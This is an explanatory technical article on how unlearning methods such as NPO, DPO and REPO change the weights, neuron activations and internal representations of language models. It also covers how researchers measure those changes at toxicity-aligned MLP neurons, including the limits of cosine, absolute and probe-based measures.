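# How localised weight edits change internal representations in language model unlearning

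## What does unlearning change in a language model, and what are keys, values and neurons?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Language models learn things from web text that their developers don't want in the model, such as private details, passages from copyrighted books, information that helps people build biological weapons, and insults and slurs. Training a new model without that text would solve the problem, but for a large model this costs too much to do on request. Unlearning methods therefore start from the trained model and adjust its weights (the numbers learned during training) in a short run of further training, called fine-tuning.

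Unlearning may require very little change to a model's weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small language model from OpenAI, to write less toxic text. Its toxicity score fell by more than half, yet all the weights in the new model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their counterparts in the old one, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The activity of certain neurons, however, did drop. Understanding how a tiny change in weights can go with a clear change in activity requires knowing what a neuron is, and the terminology can be confusing because researchers use the words "key" and "value" for two different parts of the model.

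### What counts as forgetting

For example, the benchmark TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, twenty for each. Because the authors do not exist, a model cannot have learned about them in its original training. An experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget, say, twenty of them. The 400 questions about those twenty are the *forget set*, the examples whose influence unlearning should remove. The other 3,600 are the *retain set*, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, which can still answer questions about all 200 authors.

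Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches a *retrained model*, which was trained only on the retain set. Retraining takes little compute on TOFU, so they could compare the two directly. Their "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models. A high value means that the test does not detect a difference, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

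The strict version of this standard is very hard to meet. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining would, over all the randomness of training. Matching a retrained model on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition, and neither is refusing to answer.

Toxicity does not fit this scheme well. *Position* (2026), a paper against loose use of the term, would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data, judged by comparison with a retrained model. The toxic examples that Lee, Bai and colleagues used were never training data for GPT-2, so it cannot be retrained without them. The researchers produced the examples by steering the model towards toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and paired each with a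 harmless continuation of the same sentence, making 24,576 pairs. In such work "unlearning" has the wider sense of losing a behaviour, which fits better on a three-level scale from another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). The lowest level is behavioural suppression, where the unwanted output stops under ordinary prompting but the knowledge may persist in the weights. The middle level is a weakening of the target inside the model's internal representations, and the highest is equivalence to a model that never saw the data. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

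### The DPO and NPO losses

Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that training drives down. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer y after the prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same answer. The crudest unlearning loss is the average log-probability of the answers in the forget set:

L_GA = E[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

Ordinary training raises this quantity, while unlearning lowers it by increasing the usual prediction loss, hence the name *gradient ascent*. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the process has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found on TOFU that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model that had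 undergone gradient ascent about the professions of an invented author's parents, and it produced the word "always" over and over.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from a different line of work, the training of models on human preferences. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

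Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Some papers omit the factor 1/β, which only rescales the loss. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1. The loss then falls as the preferred answer's ratio increases relative to the rejected answer's. This can happen even if both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In the toxicity experiments, y⁺ is the harmless continuation and y⁻ is the toxic one.

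Often, though, one has only the answer that should go. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the preferred term from DPO, and the result is negative preference optimisation (NPO):

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[ log σ( −β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) ] = (2/β) E[ log( 1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β ) ]

The average runs over the forget set. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a floor: however unlikely the answer becomes, the expression cannot go below zero. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, shows the difference more clearly:

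∇L_NPO = E[ W · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ], where W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

Without the weight W, this would be exactly gradient ascent. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref and the factor of 2 in the loss makes W equal 1, so the two methods take the same first step. As an answer becomes unlikely, W shrinks and the example stops changing the model's weights. How soon this happens depends on β, as a few values of W calculated from the formula show.

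| Probability of the answer, relative to the reference model | W at β = 1 | W at β = 0.1 | W at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| one thousandth | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The drop to one thousandth is in the probability of a whole answer, so the drop for each token (a word or piece of a word) can be much smaller. A twenty-token answer becomes one thousandth as likely if each token becomes about 0.71 times as likely as before.

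The last column also shows that as β goes to 0, W tends to 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. In the loss, log(1 + r^β) is close to log 2 + (β/2) log r for small β, where r is the ratio of the two probabilities. Multiplying by 2/β gives a constant plus log r, and log r differs from the gradient-ascent loss only by a term that does not depend on θ.

In a simplified setting, logistic regression on examples that barely overlap, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from the starting weights in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves away only logarithmically. They also tested NPO on TOFU, using a Llama-2 chat model with seven billion parameters and a tenth of the authors to forget. NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method they tried that reached meaningful forget quality and kept most of the model's usefulness. Raising the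 weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and usefulness, but raising it from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts.

However, the scores can make NPO look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model which language an invented novelist writes in. Before unlearning, it answered English, adding that this let her reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that exact answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then replied that she mainly writes in English. Their explanation is that probabilities must sum to one, so the probability removed from the target answer moves to other answers, and much of it goes to close paraphrases. One case does not show how common the problem is, but it shows that a low probability for the target answer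 is weak evidence that the fact has been removed.

A later variant, SimNPO, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the reference model and normalises for the answer's length.

The DPO and NPO losses are defined on the model's output probabilities, without specifying which layers or neurons should change. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO), which adds a term that acts directly on the model's hidden states.

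### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) published in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 medium uses 1,024 numbers per token. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 24 of them in GPT-2 medium, and each block adds something to it in two steps:

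h = x + Attention(x)

x_next = h + MLP(h)

These formulas leave out some rescaling steps and constant terms. The running vector is the *residual stream*. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. After the last block, the model compares the stream with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since each block only adds to the stream, we can examine what any single part contributed. Each block's input is also the sum of everything earlier blocks have added.

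The MLP multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Written out one hidden unit at a time, with x now standing for the MLP's input, this becomes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

In this formula σ is the MLP's activation function, not the sigmoid in the losses; papers use the same letter for both. Each term of the sum is one *MLP neuron* with three parts. The *MLP key vector* kᵢ holds the neuron's input weights, and the product kᵢ · x is large when the stream points in a similar direction to kᵢ. The *activation* σ(kᵢ · x) is a single number, which some papers call the coefficient. The *MLP value vector* vᵢ holds the output weights, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream.

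In a toy example, the stream has two numbers, a neuron has k = (1, 1) and v = (0, 3), and the function σ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If the stream is (2, −1), its dot product with k is 1 and the neuron adds (0, 3). If the stream is (4, −1), the product is 3 and the neuron adds (0, 9). If the stream is (−2, 1), the product is −1, so the neuron adds nothing. The key and value are weights and stay the same for every text, whereas the activation is recomputed for each token.

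The terms "key" and "value" for these vectors come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron, such as text ending in a particular word or text about television shows, so keys work as pattern detectors. The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues translated each value vector into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the key's strongest example. The words almost never matched in the lower ten layers. The rate rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, which is far above the 0.0004 per cent they give for a random guess but still a small minority of neurons.

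No single neuron determines the output either. In the same model, between a tenth and half of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical example, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues still found individual neurons linked to toxicity in GPT-2 medium. The top-ranked words of these neurons' value vectors are insults and obscenities, and subtracting one such vector from the stream made the model's output less toxic.

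Activations can also be negative. GPT-2's activation function turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero, so a neuron that looks "off" still subtracts a little of its value vector. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) measured average activations on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and found that more than 87 per cent of GPT-2 medium's neurons were below zero. A drop in activation can therefore mean that a neuron adds less of its value vector or subtracts more of it.

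Newer models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral replace this MLP with a gated unit. Each neuron gets a second vector of input weights, wᵢ, and its activation becomes the product of two terms:

mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x) · (wᵢ · x)

The first term gates the second. The output is still Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, a sum of value vectors each scaled by one number, so the same interpretation applies, as Yang and colleagues point out. But in a gated model the key vector is only half of a neuron's input weights, so comparing only the keys and values before and after unlearning would miss any change in wᵢ.

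### The other keys and values

Attention has keys and values of its own, and they do a different job. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the stream vectors of all the tokens so far. An attention head multiplies X by three weight matrices to get queries Q = XW^Q, keys K = XW^K and values V = XW^V, and then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_k ) V

For each token, the head compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, giving each a score. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask excludes all later tokens. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing too large. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices (Vaswani and colleagues used eight),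 and a further matrix W^O combines their outputs before they enter the stream.

Suppose a text about an invented author mentions that his mother was a florist and later refers to "her shop". At the token "her", an attention head's key matrix helps determine how much weight the head gives to "mother" or "florist". The value matrix determines what information the head copies from those tokens.

| Term | What it is | What it does |
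|---|---|---|
| MLP key vector | one neuron's input weights | sets how strongly the neuron fires on a token |
| MLP value vector | one neuron's output weights | gives the direction that the neuron adds to the stream |
| Attention key matrix | a weight matrix in an attention head | produces a key for every token, which affects where the head looks |
| Attention value matrix | a weight matrix in an attention head | produces a value for every token, which is what the head copies |

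People often confuse the keys and values of an MLP with those of attention, and the two are similar. Geva and colleagues note that replacing σ with a softmax in the MLP formula gives a standard key-value memory, the kind of weighted lookup that attention performs. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out this reading of the feed-forward layer. But an MLP's keys and values are fixed weights, while attention computes its keys and values from the text at hand.

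Lee, Bai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues write W_K and W_V for the two matrices of the MLP, and so does *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Vaswani and colleagues used almost the same symbols for attention. The 2025 paper also uses "keys" for the activations, which are not weights. If one paper reports that the keys changed a lot and another that they hardly changed, the two may be measuring different quantities, and both findings can be true of the same model.

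The "key and value" results on DPO, NPO and REPO concern MLP vectors. Lee, Bai and colleagues define key-vectors and value-vectors as rows and columns of the MLP matrices. Sepahvand and colleagues compare the vectors of 2,000 neurons before and after training, and neurons of this kind exist only in the MLP. Neither comparison measures changes to W^K and W^V in the attention heads. According to Geva and colleagues, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters and attention holds the other third, so the comparisons leave out a large part of the model. Testing whether edits to the attention matrices could suppress a target would require separate experiments.

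### Two meanings of "localised"

Papers on unlearning also use "localised edit" in two ways. In one, the experimenter chooses which weights can change before training starts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, describe the usual method, which scores parts of the model by how closely they seem tied to the target knowledge, then allows updates only to the high-scoring parts and freezes the rest. In their comparison of such methods, they ranked MLP value vectors and trained the top tenth with the NPO loss.

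The second use of "localized" describes an outcome. Sepahvand and colleagues call REPO's edits "localized" because, after training, the largest changes in hidden states were on toxic tokens and in the later layers. The training itself updated all the weights of their GPT-2 models. For the larger Gemma 2B they used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only small add-on matrices. LoRA limits the form of the update but does not target neurons linked with toxicity. A claim of this sort needs to be specific about what is concentrated, since a change can be narrow across tokens and still involve many weights.

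Freezing all but one layer localises the weight change, but every later layer then receives a different input, so activations can shift in all of them. Unrestricted training does not necessarily spread its effects evenly. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that DPO made small changes distributed across the layers, even though the behaviour they wanted to remove was traceable to particular neurons.

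## How is change measured at the neurons most relevant to the target?

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 MLP neurons (24 layers of 4,096), and most of them have little to do with any one unwanted behaviour. Researchers therefore compare the neurons most closely tied to the target before and after unlearning. To find these neurons, they identify a direction in the residual stream that represents the target, then rank every neuron by how closely its value vector aligns with that direction. The choice of measure for the comparison matters because some common measures do not show whether a behaviour was suppressed or strengthened.

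### Finding and ranking the neurons

The direction comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states as its input. Lee, Bai and colleagues used 561,808 comments, each with a toxic or non-toxic label. For each comment they took the residual stream at the last layer of GPT-2 medium and averaged it over the tokens, which gives one vector x̄ of 1,024 numbers. They then fitted a vector w that predicts the label from x̄. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, the probe is

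P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where σ is again the sigmoid and b is a constant. The language model's own weights stay fixed while the probe trains. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of the comments, and their probe classified the rest with 94 per cent accuracy. The vector w is the target direction: the further the stream moves along it, the more confident the probe becomes that the text is toxic.

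A probe can classify well by using information that the model does not use when it generates text. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features a probe weights most overlap only weakly with those that affect the model's behaviour. A separate check is therefore useful to show that the direction w affects the output. Lee, Bai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of w from the last layer while GPT-2 medium was generating text, and its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Yang and colleagues ran the same check on four models, and toxicity fell in all of them.

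The next step is to compute the alignment of every neuron, the cosine similarity between its value vector and w:

alignmentᵢ = (vᵢ · w) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

Lee, Bai and colleagues kept the 128 neurons with the highest alignment, Yang and colleagues kept 256, and Sepahvand and colleagues kept 2,000. In GPT-2 medium, these groups would make up 0.13, 0.26 and 2 per cent of all neurons. The first two teams got similar results with other cut-offs.

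However, a neuron can rank highly by chance. If GPT-2 medium's value vectors pointed in random directions, the top 128 would have alignments above about 0.09, and the top 2,000 above about 0.06. Yang and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test. They listed the ten vocabulary tokens closest to each value vector and asked GPT-4o whether any of them was toxic. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 medium and only three in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

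Sepahvand and colleagues added two comparison groups: the 2,000 neurons with the most negative alignment, and 2,000 random neurons from the remainder. The negative group belongs in the comparison because activations can be negative too. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small Qwen3 model, the value vectors of neurons at the "non-toxic" end of the ranking promoted swear words when the neurons' activations were negative.

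The experimenter fixes the list of neurons and the target direction, then runs both models. Lee, Bai and colleagues had each model continue 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and averaged each neuron's activation over 20 generated tokens per prompt. The unlearned model generates different words, so some of the change in activation may come from the new text and not from how the model processes it. Giving both models the same fixed text removes this problem.

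### What the common measures miss

In the definitions below, "ref" marks the reference model and "new" the unlearned one. The letter m stands for a neuron's activation, h for the residual stream at one layer and token, and u for the target direction scaled to length 1.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | cos(k_ref, k_new) for a key vector, and the same for a value vector |
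| Relative L2 distance | ‖θ_new − θ_ref‖ / ‖θ_ref‖, for all the weights θ in some part of the model |
| Mean absolute activation change | the size of m_new − m_ref, ignoring its sign, averaged over tokens |
| Layer-by-token drift | 1 − cos(h_ref, h_new) |
| Signed change in projection | (m_ref v_ref − m_new v_new) · u |

Cosine similarity does not measure changes in a vector's length. Multiplying a key vector by ten leaves its cosine with the original at exactly 1, but it can change the activation a lot. When Lee, Bai and colleagues scaled the key vectors of seven toxic neurons this way in their detoxified model, the toxic output came back. Cosines close to 1 are also easy to misread. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.99 means an angle of about 8 degrees and a difference of 14 per cent of the vector's length. At 0.9999 the difference is 1.4 per cent, a tenth as large, although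 both cosines can look like "no change".

Relative L2 distance registers changes in length, but it doesn't show whether a change has any effect. For example, changing a key vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) is a 50 per cent change, but the neuron's activation stays the same if the second component of the residual stream is always zero. Sepahvand and colleagues report the distance for whole transformer blocks, including attention, so it doesn't show how far the target neurons' own keys and values moved.

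Layer-by-token drift gives a heatmap with layers on one axis and the tokens of a text on the other. A drift of 0 means the two streams point the same way, and 1 means they are perpendicular. High drift in late layers may come from weight changes in earlier ones. Sepahvand and colleagues also apply the measure to the activations of the ten neurons most aligned with toxicity. At these neurons, the measure can miss suppression altogether. If unlearning halved all ten activations, their cosine similarity with the original activations would still be 1, so the drift would be 0.

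### Why the sign matters

Mean absolute activation change measures the neurons directly, but it doesn't show whether their activations rose or fell. Suppose two neurons have value vectors of length 1 and the same alignment with the target.

| | Neuron A | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Activation before unlearning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Activation after unlearning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Absolute change in activation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
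| Target signal before (activation × alignment) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Target signal after | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Neuron A lowers the target signal by 0.24 and neuron D raises it by the same amount, so together they add exactly as much of the target to the stream as before. The mean absolute change is still 0.6, which looks like a strong effect. An absolute measure can therefore show that unlearning disturbed the target neurons, but not that it suppressed them. For a neuron with negative alignment, a rise in activation lowers the target signal.

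The signed change in projection, which Yang and colleagues use, takes account of this. As they write it, a positive value means that the neuron now contributes less toxicity, although one caption in their appendix has the sign the other way round. When the value vector itself barely moves, the formula reduces to

(m_ref − m_new) × ‖v‖ × alignment

so the length of the value vector matters too. A neuron with a value vector twice as long has twice the effect for the same change in activation.

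Yang and colleagues also tested whether DPO lowers activations more in neurons with higher alignment. Across all the neurons in each of their four models, the correlation between alignment and the signed shift was 0.004 or less. Sepahvand and colleagues found the largest absolute changes among strongly aligned and strongly anti-aligned neurons. These findings can both be true if both groups include large increases and large decreases. Because most neurons have little alignment either way, a correlation across all of them could also miss a pattern among a few hundred at the extremes.

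The projection still measures only what a neuron adds directly to the residual stream. Later layers may amplify or cancel that contribution, so determining whether a change in activation affects the output requires an intervention.

### Patching and restoration

Activation patching involves copying activations from one model into another to see how the output changes. Yang and colleagues set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If this reduced toxicity as much as DPO does, the changes in those neurons would be enough to explain DPO's effect. Patching the 256 most aligned neurons produced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's reduction, depending on the model. This method replaces activations that normally vary from token to token with constants, which could itself affect the output. Setting the same neurons to their average activations from before DPO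 would be a useful control.

Restoration goes the other way, putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, restored MLP activations, MLP value vectors and attention outputs in separate experiments, five layers at a time. Their knowledge recovery score is

KRS = 1 − L_restored / L_unlearned

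where each L is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores for the next token. If restoration cuts this difference from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.75. Restoring the value vectors alone scored below 0.001, while restoring activations recovered much of the knowledge.

If the unlearned model answers correctly after receiving activations from the original model, that does not prove it still had the knowledge. A control experiment in *Representational Inertia* (2026) shows that the copied activations can carry the answer. *TULIP* (2026) points out that, when activations are copied in the other direction, the receiving model's later layers may supply a fact that the model already encodes, so a correct answer does not prove that the copied state contained it.

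*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) addresses part of this problem by adding a retrained model as a baseline. The original, unlearned and retrained models all process the same fixed text. The method first copies the retrained model's residual stream into the original model at one layer and records how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops. It then does the same with the unlearned model's stream. The layer's erasure score is the second drop divided by the first, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the retrained model's states lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's states lower it by 0.5, the score is 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still readable at that layer. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to layers with a larger first drop. It leaves out layers where that drop is 0.05 or less,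 since the original model can fill in the answer even with the copied states.

This score was compared with 19 other metrics on small Llama models trained on TOFU. One test measured how well each metric separated 30 models that had seen the forget set from 30 that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.971, while CKA, a standard measure of similarity between hidden states, reached only 0.648. A shift in representations is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is gone.

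In one of their examples, the answer was "historical fiction". When they tried to read it from the hidden states with the original model's output matrix, unlearning appeared to have erased 80 per cent of the knowledge. With patching, the figure was 21 per cent. The information had changed form, so a fixed readout missed it, but the original model's later layers could still use it. However, patching replaces the whole stream, so it gives a score for each layer, not for each neuron.

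### What the target direction assumes

A target direction is also a fixed readout, so it may fit some layers better than others. Early layers may represent the same concept along a different direction than later layers do. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed concept directions through the layers where they take shape, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between the directions at the start and end of that range. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes from early layers were almost perpendicular to those from late layers. There is still a case for applying a last-layer probe to the whole model, since everything an early neuron adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer counteracts it.

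For toxicity, the evidence that layers share directions is mixed. Duan and colleagues found nearly identical toxic directions in layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 medium, but lower similarity between some other layers. They argue that layers share a common set of toxic directions, partly because when they added a middle-layer direction to average hidden states, the closest vocabulary tokens became obscenities, even in the first and last layers. However, they multiplied the direction by 100 before adding it to the Qwen3 states. The result may therefore mostly reflect the added vector, so I would not take it as strong evidence that early layers use that direction.

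A neuron in an early layer can matter and still have low alignment with a last-layer probe. Yang and colleagues caution that the stronger effects they measured in later layers may come partly from where they trained the probe.

Unlearning may also rotate the direction itself, so that the original probe no longer fits the new model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that further training rotated a safety-related direction by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on distilled models (models trained to imitate another) the old probe kept between 88 and 98 per cent of its ability to separate safe from unsafe prompts. An old probe might work less well after REPO because, unlike ordinary training, REPO trains the model to defeat a classifier that reads its hidden states.

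Even in a single layer, the direction that best classifies text can differ from the average difference between toxic and non-toxic text. Suppose the first number in the stream is a toxicity signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so it points along (1, −1), while the average difference points along (1, 0). A neuron that writes (0, −1) would have an alignment of 0.71 with the probe but add nothing along the average difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found a large gap between the two directions in probes that predict whether a model would solve a task, with a median cosine of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. Ranking neurons against both directions would show how much the choice matters for toxicity.

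Representing a concept may also take several directions. Lee, Bai and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to their 128 toxic value vectors. Some directions promoted general insults and others promoted sexual terms. Yang and colleagues repeated this and found that 74.7 per cent of GPT-2 medium's value vectors aligned positively with at least one of the top three directions and negatively with another. They concluded that they could not sort neurons into consistent groups this way. But we would expect about the same figure if most neurons had no particular relation to toxicity, since three coin tosses give both heads and tails 75 per cent of the time.

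Looking only at the top-ranked neurons can also miss combined effects. If activations are equal and value vectors have the same length, ten neurons with an alignment of 0.1 together add as much along the target direction as one neuron with an alignment of 1. Duan and colleagues silenced the 500 most aligned neurons, and toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. They attribute the small drop to the remaining neurons producing toxic content in combination.

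A single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. If its activation falls on toxic prompts, the model may have lost something else too, so it is worth measuring the same neurons on the retain set. It is still unclear how serious this problem is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

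### Sparse-autoencoder features as an alternative

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a hidden state a, it computes

z = f(a W_enc + b_enc), and then a ≈ z W_dec + b_dec

where W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned weights and f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and researchers hope that features correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do. To find the features tied to a target, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) subtracts each feature's average activation on the retain set from its average on the forget set. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar selection and adds a useful control, a group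 of random features from the same dictionary.

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) use features both to carry out unlearning and to measure it in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They aim to make the model respond to a famous person's name as it would to an unfamiliar one. They first give the model known names and invented names, and record how often each feature is active on the last token of a name. A feature's recognition score is its frequency on known names minus its frequency on invented ones. For example, a feature that is active for 90 per cent of known names and 20 per cent of invented ones scores 0.7. Features above 0.4 count as "known" features, and those below −0.4 as "unknown" features.

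The method then fine-tunes the language model on the target's name. For each known feature, the loss is

max(z_pre + c, 0)

where z_pre is the feature's value before f is applied and c is a constant, set to 1. This loss reaches zero once z_pre falls to −1. For unknown features the sign of z_pre is reversed, so training pushes them up to at least 1. Unlike gradient ascent, the loss has a clear stopping point. Training on all layers at once was unstable, so the method picks one layer at random for each update.

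Yamashita and colleagues tested this on 100 real people, stopping each method before the model's score on facts about other people fell by more than 10 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 81.1 per cent of questions about the targets correctly. Their method reduced this to 46.8 per cent while barely changing accuracy on other people, compared with 69.3 per cent for the best version of NPO.

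They also compared the features before and after unlearning. Gradient ascent partly suppressed the known features but did not activate the unknown ones, whereas their method did both. This comparison is biased towards their method, because the method trains on features chosen by the same score. In a more independent check, they translated the hidden state at the target's name into its 50 closest vocabulary tokens and counted those related to the person. Gradient ascent left the share of related tokens almost unchanged, while their method reduced it substantially in the middle and later layers.

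Activation frequency counts any value above zero, so it doesn't change when a feature weakens but stays active. An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the information is gone. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), suppressed answers remained almost fully recoverable without reactivating the features that the intervention had turned off.

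## How can weights that barely move change activations so much?

An MLP neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its key vector k and its input x, and unlearning can change both. If the key becomes k + Δk and the input becomes x + Δx, the dot product changes by

Δ(k·x) = (k + Δk)·(x + Δx) − k·x = Δk·x + k·Δx + Δk·Δx

The term Δk·x comes from the neuron's own edit, while k·Δx comes from a shift in the residual stream, which reaches the neuron from earlier layers and from the attention step just before it. This second term can be large even if the neuron's key has not changed. The third term, Δk·Δx, is usually much smaller than the other two. In a gated model, the second dot product, wᵢ·x, splits the same way. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses this split for whole layers in a general theory of how training changes a network's hidden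 states.

### Why the direction of an edit matters

Suppose a key vector has length 1 before and after unlearning, and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.999. The squared length of the edit is then 2 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.002, so its length is √0.002, or about 4.5 per cent of the key's length.

The input is much longer than the key. GPT-2 rescales the stream before each MLP so that its entries have a typical size of about 1. In GPT-2 medium, 1,024 such entries make a vector of length √1,024 = 32, although learned scaling factors then alter this somewhat. If x has length 30, an edit of length 0.0447 pointing directly against it lowers the dot product by 0.0447 × 30 = 1.34. If the edit points in a random direction, only a small part of it lies along x, and the dot product typically changes by 1.34/√1,024, or about 0.04.

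GPT-2's activation function is GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a neuron that starts with k·x = 0.8, the results are:

| Edit to the key | k·x afterwards | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| cosine 0.999, random direction (here a small drop) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| cosine 0.999, directly against x | −0.54 | −0.16 |

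A small rotation is enough because the key and the input are already nearly perpendicular. With lengths of 1 and 30 and a dot product of 0.8, they are only about 1.5 degrees from perpendicular. A cosine of 0.999 between the original and edited keys corresponds to a rotation of about 2.6 degrees, which can take the key past perpendicular and make the dot product negative.

The dot product also falls by 1.34 if the key k stays the same and the input x moves by 4.5 per cent of its length directly against k. If both the key and the input change by 4.5 per cent, the product term Δk·Δx adds at most 0.06.

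Training doesn't choose directions at random. Write L for the loss and z for k·x. By the chain rule, the gradient for one token is

∂L/∂k = (∂L/∂z) x

so a step of gradient descent moves the key exactly along the input that caused the step. Yang, Simon and Bernstein prove the equivalent result for a whole weight matrix: after a step on one example, the update acts on that example's input as strongly as any update of its size could. The match is looser in practice, because training averages over many examples and most optimisers rescale the gradient. But if toxic contexts share some component of the stream, the steps add up along that component and partly cancel elsewhere.

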